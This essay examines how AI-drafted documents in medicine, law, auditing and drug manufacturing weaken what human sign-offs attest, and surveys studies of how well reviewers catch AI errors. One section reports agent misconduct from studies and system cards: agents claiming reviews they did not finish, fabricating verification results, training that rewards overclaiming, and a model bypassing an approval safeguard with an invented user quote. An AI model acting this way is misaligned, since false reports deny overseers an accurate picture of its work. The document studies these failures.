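# AI-written sign-offs in regulated work and the risk that nobody reviewed them

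## What does a signature on a regulated document assert?

Medicine, law, auditing, drug manufacturing and safety engineering all depend on documents in which a named person vouches that someone checked something. Other people act on these documents and usually can't repeat the check themselves. Until recently a person had to write the document, which normally required some contact with the facts. AI software can now draft a complete version in seconds, and the person who signs it may not have read it.

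After a clinic visit, a doctor clicks to sign a note drafted by an *AI scribe*, software that records a consultation and writes the note. The note records that the patient came in with a cough, takes two drugs for blood pressure, had clear lungs, and will come back in two weeks. By signing, the doctor might be claiming authorship (these are my words), knowledge (I was in the room and this is what happened), examination (I checked the draft against what I remember), or responsibility (I answer for any errors). Some of these claims can easily be true while others are false. For example, a doctor who signs without reading still knows what happened in the room, but doesn't know whether the note matches it.

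Responsibility differs from the other claims because the doctor makes it true by signing, whereas signing can't make it true that the doctor read the document. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a case where responsibility and review are separate. An AI agent that services loans proposes to freeze customers' accounts, and a human reviewer who handles three hundred proposals a day approves the freezes. Under data-protection law, the company remains answerable for the frozen accounts, whatever the reviewer clicked. The reviewer is what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person whose role is to absorb blame for a failure they lack the information or authority to prevent.

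### What different signers vouch for

Official definitions do not always specify which of these claims a signature makes. In CMS's *Medical Review Policies for Signature Requirements* (2024), a handwritten signature signifies "knowledge, approval, acceptance, or obligation", so it may signify any one of the four. (CMS, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, runs Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people.) When a scribe wrote the note, the doctor's signature affirms that the note adequately documents the care, without indicating how the doctor came to believe this. This part of the manual equates a signer's mark with having reviewed the document only in the exception that lets a physically disabled doctor use a rubber stamp.

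A companion leaflet, CMS's *Complying with Medicare Signature Requirements* (2024), requires a doctor who relies on a medical student's note to "review and verify" it, but a doctor who uses a scribe need only sign the note to authenticate it. According to LeadingAge, an association of care providers for older people, the July 2025 version requires a clinician to sign records transcribed by another party, including AI. This treats AI like a scribe rather than a student, which seems a little lenient. A traditional scribe takes down what the doctor dictates, but an AI scribe selects what to include and how to phrase it, and is closer to a student in that respect.

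CMS asks for more when it inspects hospitals. Its *Revised Appendix A, “Interpretive Guidelines for Hospitals”* (2009) requires each author to take a specific action to verify that they wrote or are responsible for an entry and that it is accurate. A practitioner cannot authenticate an entry that is not yet available to read, and failing to object by a deadline does not count as approval. This guidance is not on the list of changes in CMS's *Technical Corrections to the State Operations Manual (SOM) Appendix A* (2026).

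In 2002, Medicare refused to accept "Agree with above" or a bare countersignature from a senior doctor on a trainee's note, according to a report at the time by AAPC, an association of medical coders. Neither showed whether the senior doctor had been present, had evaluated the patient, or had any part in the plan of care. Medicare changed its documentation policy for teaching physicians in 2019, but the original objection was sound, and it also applies to a click under an AI draft.

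What a signature asserts varies by profession. A lawyer who signs a filing in a US federal court certifies that, after reasonable inquiry, the factual claims have support and the legal arguments have a basis in law. It hardly matters whether the lawyer wrote the filing, since senior lawyers have always signed what junior ones draft, and nobody expects the lawyer to have witnessed the events. By signing, the lawyer also takes responsibility for the filing, and Corporate Compliance Insights points out that the consequences extend to the lawyer's firm and client.

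An auditor's opinion on a company's accounts states that the company's managers, not the auditor, prepared them. The audit firm asserts that it examined evidence under professional standards, much of it by sampling, and that in its opinion the accounts are fair in all material respects. Almost all of the opinion's value comes from that examination, without which it would be a guess.

A drug batch record, which documents how a factory made one lot of a medicine, contains several kinds of signature. The operator who weighed an ingredient signs from direct knowledge. A second person signs to confirm having checked the step, and the quality unit signs to confirm having reviewed the record before the lot goes out. The FDA, the US drug regulator, has separate rules for keeping the record and for reviewing it. *Signature manifestations* (eCFR), its rule on electronic signatures, requires each one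 to include the signer's name, the date and time, and the signature's meaning, "such as review, approval, responsibility, or authorship".

Even when a signature has a stated meaning, it can leave unclear what the signer checked. A drug company wrote to the trade magazine BioPharm International after an auditor objected to its documents, which often listed up to ten reviewers by name and title without defining what each was supposed to review. Each reviewer might then rely on the others to catch problems.

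All of these documents are *assurance artifacts*, meaning documents or records whose purpose is to show that someone checked something. A *SOC 2 report* is another, in which an accountant reports whether a service company's security controls are suitably designed and, in the "Type II" version, whether they worked over a period. A *safety case* is also one, and gives a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An *attestation* is a statement by a named person or firm, on which others are entitled to rely, that something is true or was done. A *sign-off* is a signature, click or electronic approval by which a person takes responsibility for a document. One sign-off can carry several attestations, and readers may take it to carry more than the signer intended. For instance, a blog post at tianpan.co (2026) says that auditors who see an approved software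 change assume the approver read the code, understood it and answers for it. The post argues that AI-written code has broken this assumption.

### Review theater

*Review theater* is a review step that produces a record of a check without the examination the record implies. The term is recent and informal, with no settled definition, and much of its use is in blogs and self-published work. AUGMANITAI's *Code Review Theater* (2026), an entry in a self-published glossary, applies it to programmers who keep work moving by clicking "approve" on AI-written code they do not clearly understand. *When Human Review Becomes Audit Theater* (2026) describes a manager with 42 seconds to approve an AI recommendation about a job move, nine other approvals waiting, and no easy way to see why the software had discounted one of the employee's certificates. Nakrani argues that a reviewer who sees the AI's answer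 without the evidence behind it is only proofreading.

Researchers use related terms with slightly different meanings. *LAAF* (2026) contrasts "ceremonial" review, meaning formal sign-off, with substantive review, in which the reviewer actively questions the evidence and reasoning. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer lacks the practical capacity to judge independently. Naito's *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) calls review "nominal" once the volume of material persistently exceeds what reviewers can handle. These terms mostly describe the reviewer's situation, and a reviewer in any of these situations may be conscientious.

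*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines "compliance theater" by its results, as a control that looks the way the policy describes but does nothing about the risk it exists to reduce. The difference from review theater matters in unusual cases. If a reviewer reads every line of a software change and rejects it, but the system runs the change anyway, that is compliance theater but not review theater, because the examination took place.

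### Reviewed or not, correct or not

Whether someone reviewed a document is a separate fact from whether it is correct, and all four combinations occur. In an invented example, a clinic signs 1,000 AI-drafted notes, and one draft in twenty contains an error. The doctors review half of the notes and sign the other half unread. Their *catch rate*, the share of the errors in a draft that a reviewer finds and corrects before signing, is 60%. (Researchers measure real catch rates with *seeded errors*, known mistakes that they put into a document on purpose.) Each half starts with 25 faulty drafts, and the doctors fix 15 of those in the half they review.

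| | Correct when signed | Incorrect when signed |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed | 490 | 10 |
| Unreviewed | 475 | 25 |

A correct note from this pile is almost no evidence that the doctor read it. Of the 965 correct notes, 475 (49%) went unread, compared with 50% of all notes in the pile. Better drafting software makes this worse, because when errors are rarer, an error-free document is even weaker evidence that its signer read it.

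An incorrect note is more informative about whether a doctor reviewed it, but it still doesn't prove that nobody did. Of the 35 incorrect notes, 25 (71%) went unread, but a doctor reviewed the other ten and missed the problem. GovInsider's *If your AI risk register says ‘human review', send it back* describes a Florida lawyer who told an appeal court that he had found the invented authorities in an AI-generated draft, removed them and prepared a corrected version. The uncorrected draft still reached the court, so if his account is right, the filing contained errors that his review had caught.

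Stronger evidence usually has to come from what people did. The law firm Sidley describes a ruling on US officials who used ChatGPT to write rationales for grant decisions. The court found that the officials had not examined any applications, and that there was "not a scintilla of evidence" of meaningful review before they adopted the rationales.

A signature on a note tells the pharmacist who reads it that a doctor stands behind the content. If no doctor reviewed the note, that is false even when the content is correct, though a correct note may well do that patient no harm. Suppose doctors sign 1,000 AI-written notes but read only half, and errors appear in 2% of the notes they read and 5% of the rest. A pharmacist who believes the doctors reviewed every note should expect about 20 errors, but there are 35. She may skip a check of her own because she thinks a doctor has already done one.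 The same text labeled "AI draft, not reviewed" would not mislead her.

Drug law has a rough parallel. If a company breaks the manufacturing rules, any drug it makes counts as "adulterated". The FDA tells consumers that this does not necessarily mean anything is wrong with the drug, but the manufacturer no longer has grounds for saying that it is fine.

### Inattention and fabrication

An inattentive signer and a fabricator can leave identical records, because they differ in knowledge and intent, which rarely show in the document. The inattentive signer believes the document is right, or has not thought about it, and perhaps counts a quick scroll as a review. The fabricator knows that no check took place and issues the record so that others will believe one did.

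Institutions treat a missing signature differently from suspected fraud. When a Medicare claim lacks a required signature, CMS generally lets the author of the entry correct this afterwards with a signed attestation, while suspected fraud goes to a separate investigating contractor. The agency's model attestation makes a similar distinction. The doctor affirms that the entry is true, accurate and complete to the best of their knowledge, and acknowledges that falsifying or concealing a material fact can bring criminal liability.

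A doctor who ticks a box marked "I have reviewed this note" without opening it may sincerely believe that the note is accurate, and it may be, but the doctor knows that the statement about the review is false. This is worse than letting attention drift during a review, though much less serious than inventing a patient's examination. The person signing may also not be the one who knows most about how reliable the approvals are. A manager who sets a quota of three hundred a day has a fair idea of how little review each one gets.

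### Drafts without a witness

AI can also introduce made-up facts into a document without anyone intending it. A language model is a program that has extracted statistical patterns from a very large body of text. It drafts a note from the transcript and its instructions by repeatedly calculating how likely each possible next word or word fragment is and adding one to the text. Notes about coughs very often contain the words "lungs clear", so the model may write that phrase even if the doctor never listened to the patient's lungs. If nothing in the recording supports the phrase, it is a *hallucination*, which is content that an AI system states as fact without any basis in its sources. Developers have made hallucinations rarer with further training and checks against the source, but they still occur. The opposite fault is an *omission*, a fact that belongs in the document but is missing, such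 as an allergy that the patient mentioned on her way out.

The signer is supposed to catch both, but *automation bias* makes this harder. This is the tendency to accept what an automated system reports, or fails to report, instead of checking for oneself. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) summarises earlier research in which people skipped independent verification most often when they had a lot else to think about, and adds that fluent explanations make AI advice seem more credible. Measuring how often reviewers of AI drafts miss errors requires experiments.

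*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) uses the standard division of these errors into two forms. In a *commission error*, the reviewer follows wrong advice from the machine, as when a doctor reads an incorrect "lungs clear" and lets it stand. In an *omission error*, the reviewer misses a problem that the machine did not flag. If the scribe highlights two doubtful passages and the doctor checks only those, a wrong dose in an unhighlighted line goes through. An omission error is a lapse by the reviewer, and the missed problem need not be an omission from the document. It can be, as when a doctor fails to notice a missing allergy because nothing on the screen drew attention to it.

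## How does AI make it easier to certify a check that never happened?

Long before software could write the certificates, people were certifying checks they had not done. The best-known American case comes from the mortgage crisis.

### Foreclosure affidavits and surgical checklists

In many US states, a lender must go to court to foreclose on a house. An employee of the company that manages the loan swears an affidavit, a written statement that claims personal knowledge of the debt and the missed payments. In the summer of 2010, lawyers for borrowers fighting foreclosure questioned some of these employees under oath, including people who signed for GMAC Mortgage, J.P. Morgan Chase and Wells Fargo, some of the largest companies in the business. Their answers drew attention to *robo-signing*, which the Congressional Research Service, in *“Robo-Signing” and Other Alleged Documentation Problems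 in Judicial and Nonjudicial Foreclosure Processes*, describes as having a few people sign a large number of affidavits and other legal documents. The trade paper Banker & Tradesman reported accusations that signers got through hundreds of documents a day without proper review; someone signing 400 in an eight-hour shift would have 72 seconds for each.

The Congressional Oversight Panel's *Examining the Consequences of Mortgage Irregularities for Financial Stability and Foreclosure Mitigation* (2010) described a best case and a worst case. In the best case, a handful of employees had skipped a procedure but the facts in the affidavits were right, so the banks could swear new ones and continue. In the worst case, the mass signing hid that the companies could not prove what the law required. In both cases the signers had sworn to knowledge they did not have, and nobody could tell from an affidavit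 which case it belonged to. According to HousingWire, the big loan companies began refiling hundreds of thousands of affidavits.

Hospitals have had a less obvious version of the problem. A surgical safety checklist asks the team in the operating room to stop before the first cut and confirm details aloud, such as the patient's name, the procedure and any allergies. Levy and colleagues (2012), in *Implementing a surgical checklist*, sent observers to 142 operations on children. The hospital's records showed that the teams had complied with this part of the checklist every time. The observers saw no team complete all 13 items, and the average was 4. Probably few of these people thought they were falsifying anything. A team that has confirmed the name and the procedure may feel that it has "done the checklist", and the record shows the same tick whether the team completed four items or thirteen.

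False sign-offs also make it hard to learn whether checklists work. Haynes and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, reported that the death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% when eight hospitals around the world adopted one. Urbach and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, studied 101 hospitals that reported using checklists in nearly all operations. The death rate there fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a change that could have been due to chance. The patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape thought the most likely explanation was that the Ontario teams had not really used the checklist. He may be right, though Ontario's death rate was low to begin with, which left less room for improvement. The hospitals' own compliance figures can't show which explanation is correct, because they would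 have been high either way.

### Confidence without knowledge

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, described the general pattern in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997). During the 1980s and 1990s, audits in Britain spread from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. The auditors often had neither the time nor the expertise to judge the work itself, so they examined the organisation's systems for controlling it, such as policies, minutes and records. Organisations responded by producing records that auditors could examine. Power calls the result a ritual because it reassures outsiders without letting them see how much evidence supports the reassurance.

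Power did not accuse auditors of fraud, and an audit with ritual elements can still find problems. But people who trust audits too much rarely discover this from experience, because careful and careless auditors will both give a sound company a clean opinion.

Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, named a related problem in engineering. *Probative blindness* occurs when a safety activity raises people's confidence in safety more than their knowledge of it. Rae and Alexander find it both in the history of accidents and in everyday safety work. Suppose a team checks a new machine by spending a day closing every item on an older machine's hazard list. Everyone leaves more confident, but if the new machine's main danger is not on the list, the team has learned nothing about it.

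That would not be review theater, since the team did examine something. But the same question exposes both problems: would the result have looked different if things had been bad? For a document, the question is whether it would look any different if nobody had done the check.

### What a complete document is evidence of

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, turns that question into arithmetic. Suppose that someone truly reviewed 80% of the documents in a large pile. A complete, specific document appears in 95% of the reviewed cases and in 20% of the unreviewed ones, because people who skip a check tend to leave gaps or write something vague. (All of these numbers are invented.) For a document that is complete and specific, the probability that someone reviewed it is

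(0.80 × 0.95) ÷ (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.20) = 0.76 ÷ 0.80 = 95%.

Now suppose that AI drafts everything, and a complete, specific document appears in 95% of the unreviewed cases too. The probability becomes

(0.80 × 0.95) ÷ (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.95) = 0.76 ÷ 0.95 = 80%.

The probability that a review took place is the same as it was before anyone looked at the document, so the document is no longer evidence of a review. Its value as evidence depends on how often reviewed cases produce a good-looking document compared with unreviewed ones. That ratio was 95 to 20, or 4.75, and has fallen to 1. A smaller change would weaken the evidence without eliminating it. If only 60% of unreviewed cases produced a good-looking document, the probability of a review would be 86%.

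Counting documents brings out a second loss. With 1,000 documents in the pile, the numbers are:

| | Complete and specific | Incomplete or vague |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed, before AI | 760 | 40 |
| Unreviewed, before AI | 40 | 160 |
| Reviewed, with AI | 760 | 40 |
| Unreviewed, with AI | 190 | 10 |

Before AI, an inspector who followed up every incomplete document would have looked at 200, of which 160 were unreviewed. With AI, the same rule turns up 50 documents, of which 10 are unreviewed. The other 190 unreviewed documents are complete, so the inspector doesn't follow them up. Incomplete paperwork used to be a fairly good sign that a document hadn't been properly checked, but in this example it no longer is.

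Keeping the review rate at 80% in the example is also optimistic, because some people presumably do their checks partly to avoid leaving a visible gap in the paperwork. If AI fills those gaps and the share of documents that anyone reviews drops to 50%, a complete document has a 50% chance of having been reviewed.

The gap between 95% and 20% existed because a false record took more effort to write than a true one. A technician who has just tested a pump can write down the pressure in a few seconds, while one who has not must invent a figure that fits the other figures. Templates had already narrowed the gap, and robo-signing depended on them. But template text is generic, and an inspector who sees identical wording in fifty files has a reason to ask questions. A language model removes the effort of being specific, which templates mostly could not do. It can mention the particular pump, last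 month's repair and a plausible pressure, and word each record differently.

Economists have measured this kind of loss in hiring, where a well-tailored application used to show that the applicant had made an effort. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied applications on Freelancer.com, where clients hire people for short jobs. Employers would pay noticeably more for workers with tailored applications before language models arrived, but not afterwards. The economists then used a model of the market to simulate what happens when written applications carry no information about ability. Compared with the market before language models, workers in the top fifth by ability were hired 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Both figures depend on their market model being about right.

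*Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) studied a freelancing platform that gave some workers a tool for writing cover letters. These workers' letters matched the job posts better, and the workers got more replies. But the link between a well-matched letter and a reply weakened by 51% once the tool was available, and employers turned to other evidence, such as applicants' work histories.

Employers could make that switch because they find out fairly soon whether they hired the wrong person, and because they had work histories to consult. People who rely on a signed record often have neither advantage. A pharmacist may never learn that a doctor signed a note without reading it, and usually has no second record to check. I therefore expect trust in signed records to adjust more slowly than trust in cover letters did, although nobody seems to have measured this.

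### How a system comes to report a check that nobody did

In a hypothetical example, a company must show every quarter that it can restore its data from backups. It gives the job to an *AI agent*, a language model that runs in a loop with software that lets it open files and run commands. The company's system rejects the form if the field for the restore test result is blank, and the field has no option for "not done".

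When AI fills in the test result on a form, the most likely text is a pass, just as it is "lungs clear" in a note about a cough, because companies seldom file forms saying they skipped a test. Even an ordinary template can include an auditor's conclusion before the audit begins.

The agent may also have done some real work. It might list the backup files, find one from last night, and write "restore test successful", even though nobody has tried to restore anything from it. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, found many cases of this kind in records of real programming sessions. In one, an agent tested a software plugin against a stand-in for the real program, saw it start in 19 milliseconds, and assured the user that it would start without hanging, but it hung as soon as the user tried it.

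Training can make AI agents more likely to report checks they never did. Developers improve agents partly through *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. Suppose the task is to review 40 files and the grader sees only the final report. A report that claims all 40 were reviewed gets the same score whether the model opened 40 or 25. A report that admits to only 25 may well score lower. Over many rounds, training then makes the model less likely to admit gaps. As tasks get longer, doing all the work takes more steps, while falsely claiming to have done it takes no more than before.

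Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, offer two versions of this explanation. In the first, graders can't tell finished work from work that is only claimed to be finished, so training rewards the claim. In the second, the training tasks were short enough that models always finished them, so claims to be finished were always true and nothing in training taught the model whether the claim or the work mattered. Better graders would fix the first problem but would do little about the second without harder tasks. Smyth and colleagues did not test either version, but they cite OpenAI's own account of o3, a 2025 model that made false claims about its actions. OpenAI attributed those claims to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful.

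Graders are not always easy to fool. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which fixed persuasive answers with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons against a real model's answers. But they also cite Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model trained to predict the output of software tools learned to insert assurances of success into its predictions, and its scores from an AI judge rose without any gain in accuracy.

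When the backup form reaches a manager, it has a date, a file name and a clear result. The manager signs it, perhaps after reading it with some care. The company now has a record of a test that never took place, though no person decided to fabricate one. Under the earlier distinction between inattention and fabrication, the manager was at worst inattentive, but it is less clear how to classify what the agent did.

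### How often agents report work they did not do

Nearly all the measurements come from software work, because coding agents leave a log of every file they open and every command they run. Researchers can compare an agent's report with its log, which they usually can't do for a doctor or an auditor.

Smyth and colleagues tested 12 models on five review jobs, including a security audit, a go/no-go check on releasing a payments service, and vetting mathematical proofs before sign-off. Every job was feasible, and all the files fitted within the amount of text each model can handle at once. The scoring was lenient, since an agent got credit for a file if it had seen a single line found only in that file. But agents left at least one file entirely unread in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs.

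The agent explicitly claimed to have reviewed everything in 52.8% of these incomplete runs, did not mention the gap in another 27.5%, and admitted it in the remaining 19.6%. The share of incomplete runs with a misleading report ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

An agent opened every file in 366 of the 1,140 runs, or 32%. At most 988 runs produced a report that mentioned no gap, made up of those 366 and the 622 with misleading reports. If all 366 complete runs produced such a report, then 37% of the reports that mentioned no gap came from a complete review. Reading one of these reports raises the probability of a complete review from 32% to 37%, which is very little for a document meant to record what the agent reviewed.

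Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 77%, but their reports warned readers that the review was incomplete. In another experiment, six of the models had to hand parts of the job to other agents. They covered more files, but when the review was still incomplete, between 83% and 100% of the reports failed to disclose it, depending on the model. Smyth's team designed the jobs to be demanding, and easier ones did not reliably produce the behavior, so these rates should not be read as typical of all agent work.

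Figures from ordinary use are lower but still high. Yang and colleagues drew a random sample of sessions between programmers and coding agents and checked 435 of the agents' work reports against the logs. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). They also examined 339 such claims that agents had admitted to after users challenged them. About 69% overstated what the work had achieved. Only 4% misstated which actions the agent had taken, and 6% misreported the outcome of a check.

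AI agents seem to invent a step fairly rarely, and more often use a real result to support a bigger claim than it justifies. One agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The health check was real, but it was for the previous version. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) makes a similar distinction for scientific papers written by AI agents, separating numbers that no experiment produced from numbers that came from a different experiment, metric or run. Misattributed results are probably harder for a signer to catch, because asking for evidence will turn up a real result.

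An AI agent can also misreport work it did well. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) counted confirmed false claims of completion by five models, from 17 for Claude Opus to 55 for Claude Sonnet. Every model made some of these claims in runs that fully passed. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which classified failures that users described, found that 679 cases (10.3%) involved an agent misreporting what it had done. That percentage is a share of complaints, not tasks, and it excludes false reports that users never noticed.

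AI developers publish the results of their own tests in *system cards*, the safety reports that accompany new models, and these results show real improvement. In June 2026 Anthropic described a test in which a model has to summarise a coding session from a log that contains obvious failures, such as tests that did not pass. Most earlier Claude models gave dishonest summaries more than half the time. Digital Applied (2026), a blog that went through the card, gives the rate of dishonest summaries as 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 3.7% for Opus 4.8 and 4.6% for the newer Fable 5.

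But Smyth and colleagues also tested Fable 5, and 40 of its 53 incomplete reviews (75%) came with a misleading report. The two results are compatible because the failures in Anthropic's test are in the log for the model to mention, while in the file reviews nothing fails and the model has to notice what it never opened. A skipped check is closer to the file reviews, since it leaves no error message.

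OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresents finished work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5 in simulated ChatGPT conversations. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Sol makes misleading statements about coding work, including false reports of verification, four times as often as Astra. OpenAI picked those coding tasks to provoke dishonesty, so the ratio is a better guide to ordinary use than the rates themselves.

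The cards also describe individual cases, some involving verification itself. Sol edited a research draft to say that an equation "had been computed and verified" when, according to OpenAI, it knew this was untrue. When Claude Mythos 5 could not find a software package's published checksum, a short code that lets people confirm nobody has altered a file, it made up the verification. Anthropic found security-related fabrications like this in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored.

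Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that the model falsely claims to have finished tasks less often than its predecessors. But it also describes a session in which a safeguard required the user's explicit approval before a destructive operation. Fable 5.1 met the requirement by making up a quote in which the user asked for the deletion.

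## How well do people catch errors in what an AI has drafted for them?

In the experiment that measured this most directly, a 2025 simulation, primary care doctors who edited AI-drafted replies to patients let through about two thirds of the faulty ones. Radiologists seem to do better with draft reports, and a large study of their everyday work found faster reporting with no measurable loss of quality. Nearly all of this research comes from medicine, and much of it tests AI advice rather than AI-written text.

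### Where attention goes

Most of the reviewers in these experiments were experienced professionals, so inexperience is a poor explanation for what they missed. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed earlier studies of people working with automated systems and traced many of the mistakes to attention. *Automation complacency*, meaning poor monitoring of a machine, appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. Researchers had usually treated it separately from automation bias, but Parasuraman and Manzey argued that the two overlap and that both depend on the person, the situation and the machine.

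Suppose a doctor has thirty draft replies to approve and a full waiting room. The first ten drafts are fine, so checking them changed nothing, and she could have spent that time helping patients. She starts to read faster. She rarely hears about errors she missed, so she has no reason to slow down again. She may still look at every line but take in less of it.

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as beginners. They also concluded that simple practice doesn't cure complacency, and that training or instructions can't prevent automation bias, which they found in teams as well as individuals. If they are right, a reminder to "review carefully" will achieve little, and a second signature may add less protection than it appears to.

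Only experiments with drafts can measure how often people catch errors in a draft. Experiments on advice measure how far people rely on a machine when it is wrong, which is related but may overstate or understate how often they miss errors in a draft. A radiologist who sees the software's opinion of an image still has to give an answer, whereas a doctor who gets a draft can accept all of it by doing nothing.

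### Editing a draft

Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians around Baltimore and Washington 18 messages each from fictitious patients, with AI-drafted replies to edit and send. Four of the drafts contained serious errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists them: a mistake in a drug's name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication, as a stomach bug.

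In the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, 20 physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. The average physician missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one dealt with all four. At least 13 physicians missed each error, and only five noticed the problem with a child's diagnosis. Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts unedited.

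Some physicians also edited a faulty draft but left the error in. At least 65% of the 20 physicians missed each error and at most 45% sent the draft untouched, so at least four must have changed something else in each faulty draft. They had reviewed the draft in some sense, perhaps softening the tone or adding a greeting. An edit is therefore better evidence that someone opened a document than that they checked its facts.

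*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that Biro's physicians caught omissions and objective errors at about the same rate, between a quarter and a third of each, even though an omission leaves no wrong sentence to notice. The comparison is based on only four faulty drafts, so it can't establish much about omissions in general.

The catch rate is well below the 60% assumed for the invented clinic in the first section. If the doctors there caught only a third of errors, they would leave about 17 in the notes they reviewed, rather than ten. The unread half would have 25. Review would still help, but much less than a patient might assume from the signature.

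After the exercise, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the drafts and 75% thought them safe to use. This is understandable, because a physician who misses an error has no reason to trust the drafts less. The experiment had no comparison group that answered the same messages from scratch, and some of these physicians might have missed the blood clot without AI drafts. The result therefore shows how weak the review was, but not how much of that weakness the drafts caused.

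In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024), one qualified radiologist and two trainees reported on 20 chest CT scans. They started from a simulated AI draft for half of the scans and from the usual template, which describes a normal chest, for the other half. Half of the drafts contained between one and three deliberate errors. The median time per report fell from 573 to 435 seconds with the drafts. An independent radiologist found an average of 0.27 clinically significant errors in each AI-assisted report and 0.38 in each of the others, a difference that could easily be chance.

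These readers probably caught a fair number of the planted errors. If faulty drafts were spread evenly, about 15 of the 30 AI-assisted reports began with at least one error, yet the finished reports contained only about eight significant errors from any source. But some of the planted errors may have been too minor to count. The comparison was also lenient, because a template that describes a normal chest is itself a wrong draft whenever the patient has an abnormality. The study had only three readers, too few to detect a modest loss of accuracy, and four of the researchers worked part-time for a radiology AI company.

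The best evidence in favour of AI drafts comes from reports on real patients. In *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025) studied an AI system at Northwestern Medicine, a group of 12 hospitals in the Chicago area. The system drafted a report for each X-ray within seconds, and a limited group of radiologists could edit the draft instead of dictating from scratch. The researchers compared 11,980 reports produced with the drafts to 11,980 that the same radiologists had produced before they had them. Average documentation time fell from 189 to 160 seconds, or 15.5%. They found no such change among radiologists who didn't use the drafts.

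Other radiologists rated 800 of the reports without knowing which had begun as AI drafts, and found no significant difference in clinical accuracy or writing quality. Radiologists later added corrections, called *addenda*, to 17 of the AI-assisted reports and 16 of the earlier ones.

These radiologists also edited the drafts substantially. For a typical chest X-ray, the words they inserted, deleted or replaced came to 31% of the draft's length, and for other X-rays, 63%. The AI was a small model by current standards, and its drafts evidently needed work. Radiologists may edit less attentively once most drafts need no changes.

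Huang and colleagues didn't plant errors, so their study can't measure what share of errors reviewers catch. It is also better at ruling out a general decline in quality than an increase in rare, serious mistakes. If 1% of reports written without AI contained a dangerous miss, a sample of 400 would contain about four. If AI drafts doubled that rate, the 400 written with AI would contain about eight, and chance alone could produce that difference. Addenda are also limited, because they record only the errors that someone noticed later.

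*A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* also reports that junior radiologists who edited AI drafts scored higher for report quality than juniors who wrote their own reports, averaging 4.36 against 4.12. A senior radiologist then revised every report before anyone used it.

These radiology results are consistent with Biro's. Reports can improve on average even if reviewers catch few of the drafts' errors, as long as the drafts contain fewer errors than the reviewers would have made alone. The tasks also differ, since a radiologist has the scan on the screen and has to look at it anyway, while a doctor answering a message has to work out from a few lines of text what the draft should have asked. That may be why radiologists seem to do better, though no experiment has compared the two tasks directly.

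### Following advice

Research on advice has a longer history, and much of it comes from mammography. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and that 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% and 46% correctly.

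The 60-point drop among inexperienced readers overstates the harm from bad advice. It is the difference between their results with right suggestions and with wrong ones, so it also includes whatever help the right ones gave. Measuring the harm alone would require the same people to read the same images without advice.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, Radiology, July 2026) compared how well people read mammograms with and without AI. Ten readers from Britain's National Health Service, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms alone, then read the same 60 six weeks later with commercial software that marks suspicious areas. The researchers had chosen a set with many software errors, including 14 cancers that the software failed to mark. The median share of those 14 that readers found fell from 71% alone to 39% with the software, or from ten cancers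 to between five and six.

These are omission errors, in which readers missed cancers that the software had also missed. The readers' eyes paused 0.44 times per second, compared with 0.47 when reading alone. That is a fall of only 6%, while the share of cancers found fell by almost half. Perhaps readers dismiss a faint shadow more easily when the software hasn't marked it, in which case much of the drop in detection came from how they judged what they saw. The pause rate can't confirm this, because it doesn't show whether anyone's eyes rested on the tumour.

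Readers spent longer on cases the software had marked. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives a median reading time of 34 seconds for cases with four or more marks and 25 seconds for cases with none. A clinic that measured only speed would therefore judge the unmarked cases to have gone better.

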